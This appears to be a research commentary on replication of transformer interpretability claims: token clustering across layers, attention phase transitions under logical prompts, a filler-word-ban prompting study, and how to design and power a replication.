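Independent researchers have repeated several of the findings described so far, but these concern training, hidden states or generated text. The most direct claim of a phase transition in attention patterns rests on the experiment on logical prompts, which nobody except Pender appears to have repeated as of December 2026. The table below gives the replication record for the main claims. Its last row covers the theory that tokens cluster as they pass through the layers. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proved this for idealised attention, and *Part 1*, the first of a planned series of blog posts, tested it in trained models.

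| Claim | Original work | Repeated by | Models in the repeat | Independent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical prompts change attention graphs | Pender | Pender | GPT-2, Qwen 0.5B | No | Difference found again, hyperbolic interpretation withdrawn |
| Paradoxes raise the rank of attention | Bae | Bae | Four models | No | No rise on average with new prompts and a different measure |
| Good text tips into bad after a predictable delay | Johnson and Huo | Huo and Johnson | One larger model | No | Length of the delay not tested |
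| Generated text changes at a critical sampling temperature | Nakaishi and colleagues | Several groups, with other measures | Pythia, Qwen and others | Yes | Changes found, but at different temperatures |
| Familiar words take on the geometry of a hidden graph | Park and colleagues | Lepori and colleagues | Gemma 3, OLMo-2-13B | Yes | Same geometry, which the models hardly use |
| Induction heads form abruptly in training | Olsson and colleagues | Baherwani and colleagues | Pythia, five sizes | Yes | Abrupt between saved versions, absent in some small models |
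| Tokens cluster across layers | Geshkovski and colleagues | *Part 1* | GPT-2, ALBERT, BERT | Yes | Clusters found, but not the predicted steady rise in energy |

Anyone could repeat the logical-prompt experiment, because version 3 of *Logic as a Hyperbolic Actuator* includes the Python scripts. Two related works don't test it. Kim and colleagues measured a similar curvature of attention graphs, but used it to check mathematical reasoning. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) suggests that hidden states in deeper layers have hyperbolic geometry, but only as a hypothesis to guide measurement.

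### Clusters without a steady rise in energy

In the clustering theory, if the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, attention can only pull tokens together. An "interaction energy" must then rise from layer to layer:

E = Σ exp(β·s(i,j)) / (2βn²),

where s(i,j) is the similarity of tokens *i* and *j*, n is the number of tokens, β multiplies the attention scores, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each token with itself. For two tokens and β = 1, the energy rises from 0.98 to 1.09 when their similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the energy falls, some tokens must have moved apart.

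*Part 1* tested four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT, and BERT on eight texts, including Python code and part of a French novel, and on a string of full stops as a control. Clusters appeared in every model and lasted for several layers. They formed and merged at similar depths whatever the text, so the prompt mattered less than the network. But in every trained model the energy fell at some layer, for every text and every β.

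The claim that clusters appear everywhere is weaker than it sounds, because the clustering program counted as few as two tokens as a cluster, such as two occurrences of "the" with similar hidden states. A stricter measure is the share of token pairs with a similarity above 0.9. The share was between 1% and 16% in GPT-2 Large and XL, compared with about 75% in an untrained copy of GPT-2 Large. In an untrained ALBERT, the share reached 100% by about the third layer, while the trained model had hardly any such pairs at its normal depth of 12 layers.

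Results from untrained copies reversed the post's main conclusion. An early version described clustering as learned because an untrained model did not show it. The revised version reports that untrained models cluster faster and that training counteracts clustering. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* supports the revision, since it found that similarity rises steadily only with random weights.

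The falling energy doesn't refute the theorem, because trained models don't meet its assumptions. A trained value matrix can reverse some directions, moving a token away from the tokens it attends to. The value matrix also seems to affect how fast tokens collapse. The theory predicts faster collapse in higher dimensions, but ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapsed more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768. *Part 1* found that collapse speed followed the size of the value matrix's largest eigenvalue instead. The details need checking, because the post estimates that ALBERT-xlarge would take about 75 layers to collapse, but the formula in its early version, log 0.9/log 1.278, equals −0.43.

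### A signal that the mask can produce

*Part 1* also asked whether attention splits the tokens into separate groups. For each head, it rescaled the attention pattern until every row and column summed to one, then calculated the Fiedler value. Every head in GPT-2 scored low for every text, which would normally mean that the tokens form groups with few links between them. However, the heads of the untrained GPT-2 Large also scored about zero, so *Part 1* suspended the result.

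With a causal mask, rescaling an attention pattern until every row and column sums to one removes every link between tokens, whatever the head has learned. In the pattern for "Snow melts in spring", the token "Snow" can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. That weight alone brings the first column's sum to one, so the attention from later tokens to "Snow" must shrink to zero. Then "melts" can attend only to itself, and the same happens in each later column.

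The early version of the post proposed subtracting the Fiedler value that evenly spread attention would have under the same mask. That can't recover the signal, because this value is also about zero. Leaving the columns unchanged, as Noël did for mathematical proofs, avoids the problem. The comparison is informative in ALBERT, which has no causal mask. Some trained heads had low values, while the untrained ones averaged about 0.97, so training must have produced the separation.

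### When the control works best

*Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) shows how a good control can undermine an appealing theory. The study was designed to confirm Jehu-Appiah's earlier finding that telling models to avoid all forms of "to be" improved some kinds of reasoning and harmed others. In the earlier work, the gains and losses were correlated between models, with a coefficient as strong as −0.75. Jehu-Appiah concluded that avoiding the verb forced models to reason differently, but had compared the ban only with an unrestricted prompt.

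The new study added a ban on 20 filler words, such as "very" and "just". These words play no part in logic, so the ban was supposed to have no effect. Six models answered 130 questions of seven types, four times under each instruction.

| Added instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Avoid "to be" | 86.7% |
| Check assumptions and consider alternatives | 87.2% |
| Avoid "to have" | 88.4% |
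| Avoid filler words | 89.7% |

Without the filler-word ban, the results would have seemed to support the original theory, since avoiding "to be" outperformed the unrestricted prompt. Jehu-Appiah also committed the predictions to version control before scoring any answers, which made them hard to reinterpret afterwards.

The correlation between models disappeared. Over the 15 pairs of models, it averaged 0.005 and ranged from −0.856 to 0.539. With seven types of question, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the 15 tests were independent, noise alone would produce at least one significant correlation with a probability of 54%.

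The percentages in the table pool unequal numbers of answers from each model, because the analysis excluded answers that broke a ban or contained no recognisable result. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 182 answers without an added instruction, and GPT-4o contributed 513. If every model counts equally, the filler-word ban still comes first, with 89.3%, but the instruction to check assumptions drops to 82.6%, below the 84.1% for avoiding "to be". The control's success is therefore better supported than the order of the other instructions. Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any restriction on wording disrupts fluent but shallow answers, but this explanation came after the results and needs a separate test.

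### Prompts that become logical by degrees

A replication of the logical-prompt claim should begin by rerunning Pender's scripts with the original prompts. This would show which layer contains "Heads 4 and 5", which curvature formula produced the baseline of 50 to 70, and how much the values vary between prompts. The replication should then replace the two prompt categories with a graded series of new prompts.

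Short sentences of one form are enough to build it:

- The lamp is lit and the door is open.
- The lamp is lit if the door is open.
- The lamp is lit while the door is open.

A sentence that joins two clauses with "and" or "while" states two facts, and one that uses "if" states a condition. Each prompt would contain up to 100 such sentences about different things, in random order. The control parameter is the share of sentences that use "if" instead of "and". A parallel series would replace "and" with "while". Both "if" and "while" are rarer than "and", so the two series change the vocabulary in similar ways, but only the "if" series becomes more logical. Adding other words of each kind, such as "unless" and "before", would guard against a head that responds to one particular word.

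Each sentence has about ten tokens, including the full stop, if every word is a single token. Experimenters need to check this for each tokeniser and replace any word that splits into several tokens. Prompts of 25, 50 and 100 sentences then have about 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, all within GPT-2's limit of 1,024.

A replication should also vary the subject matter. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expressed the same logical propositions through different topics to separate logical structure from meaning. A replication could do the same and reserve some topics, not just some prompts, for the final test. A list of conditions is not an argument, whatever its topic, so testing for reasoning also requires the reordered valid and invalid arguments about the lamp and the door.

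A reply in the forum thread *LLM "curving" via prompting* gives advice for a related case, a prompt that supposedly reshapes a model's internal geometry. It recommends comparing the prompt with one that shares only its vocabulary and another of the same length with unrelated abstract content. It also advises saving the model and tokeniser versions and the exact token sequence, because chat software adds hidden markers to what the user types.

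### Baselines and measures

One baseline is the same prompts with their words shuffled. If shuffled "if" prompts differ from shuffled "and" prompts as much as the originals do, the vocabulary alone explains the effect.

Random weights are the other essential baseline, but an ordinary untrained network may be too easy a comparison. Its attention is often nearly even, so it might show no difference between prompts because its heads hardly respond to content. Experimenters can also shuffle the numbers within each trained weight matrix, which preserves their sizes but removes their structure. Several shuffles are necessary, since any one could be unusual.

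A replication should use only a few measures, fixed in advance, such as the first token's share of attention, normalised row entropy and one formula for curvature. Kim and colleagues included a useful control for curvature, a classifier that received the same transformed attention weights without the curvature calculation. They also point out that some values are automatic. Under their formula, an edge from the last token to the first has a curvature of exactly 2, because no edge enters the last token and none leaves the first. No edge can score higher, so any graph containing this edge has a maximum curvature of 2, whatever the prompt.

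If a program labels the prompts, someone should check a sample of its labels by hand. Jehu-Appiah's first program for detecting filler words was right in only 8 of 29 hand-checked cases, largely because it counted the "rather" in "rather than" as filler.

A replication should test models from several families, with several sizes in each. Models within a family often share training data, so they are not independent cases. If the direction of an effect were random in each family, three families would all show the same direction a quarter of the time, and six families would do so one time in 32.

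### How many prompts are enough

The required number depends on the effect size d, which is the difference between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. To detect an effect with 80% probability, the number of prompts per class is roughly

n = 2(z + 0.84)²/d²,

where z depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. A medium effect has a d of 0.5. For one test, n is then 2 × 2.80²/0.25, or about 63. A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation raises this to 64.

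Testing every head requires a stricter level. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so dividing 5% by 144 gives 0.00035 and raises z to 3.58.

| Tests | Level for each test | Prompts per class (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 63 |
| 144 (every head in GPT-2 small) | 0.00035 | 156 |
| 576 (four measures for each of those heads) | 0.000087 | 182 |
| 1,024 (every head in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads) | 0.000049 | 192 |

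The same small correction adds three or four prompts to each of the last three rows, so 160 per class is a sensible minimum for 144 heads. Running seven times as many tests (1,024 instead of 144) increases the number of prompts by less than a quarter. If d is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the requirement for 144 heads rises from 156 prompts per class to about 980. The abstracts of Pender's two studies give no effect size in these units, so d = 0.5 is an assumption that a pilot experiment should check.

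Minimal pairs considerably reduce the number needed. If the measurements for the two prompts in a pair correlate at 0.8, about 40 pairs are enough for 144 heads. The sentences above allow this reduction because swapping "and" for "if" leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. But 40 pairs cover few topics, so 160 would still be better for a claim about logical prompts in general.

Attention heads that pass a strict test tend to look stronger than they are, because luck helped some of them pass. Retesting them on prompts the experimenter didn't use to choose them gives a fair estimate of their strength. If five heads pass the first test, each must be retested at a significance level of 0.01, which takes about 95 prompts per class.

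The full series is larger but still practical. It has 160 prompts for each combination of 11 shares of "if" sentences and three prompt lengths, or 5,280 in total, and a program can generate them from templates.

### Testing what the heads do

The sentences can also be used for an intervention. The answer to "Is the lamp lit?" is yes after "The lamp is lit and the door is open" but unknown after "The lamp is lit if the door is open". An experimenter can record the selected heads' attention patterns on the "if" prompt and insert them into a run on the "and" prompt. The patterns match cell by cell because the prompts have the same number of tokens. If these patterns carry the condition, the model should become less confident that the lamp is lit, and inserting the same heads' "and" patterns into a run on the "if" prompt should leave it too confident.

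The result needs a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. *I Found Catastrophe Geometry in GPT-2's Residual Stream*, the account of the "fold" experiment, reports a similar control in which none of 100 random directions caused a jump. The true share of random directions that would cause one is therefore probably below 3%. The model must also be able to answer the question, which may rule out GPT-2.

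### Which result would support which claim

The regime claim would gain support if, in held-out prompts, replacing "and" with "if" changed the selected heads more than replacing it with "while" did. The difference should have the same direction across model families and disappear when the words are shuffled. With 160 prompts per class, the 95% interval for d is about ±0.22 around the estimate, so an estimate near zero for a given head would rule out a medium effect in that head.

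To test the claim of a steep change, the experimenter should measure only the rows for "and" sentences, for the same reason as with mixed code and prose. Suppose attention in those rows hardly changes until 40 of the 100 sentences contain "if", and has changed almost completely by 50. The claim has good support if many heads switch in that interval and the scores before softmax switch too. A score gap that grows in proportion to the number of "if" sentences would instead point to ordinary softmax behaviour.

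The sharpening claim depends on what happens to this interval in longer prompts. Suppose the change is always centred where half the sentences contain "if".

| Sentences in the prompt | Width if the change sharpens | Width if it is a crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 sentences (40%) | 10 sentences (40%) |
| 50 | 10 sentences (20%) | 20 sentences (40%) |
| 100 | 10 sentences (10%) | 40 sentences (40%) |

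If the width shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, as in the simplest softmax model, it would fall from 40% at 250 tokens to only 32% at 1,000 and about 25% at 8,000. Testing the sharpening claim therefore requires models with longer contexts than GPT-2's.
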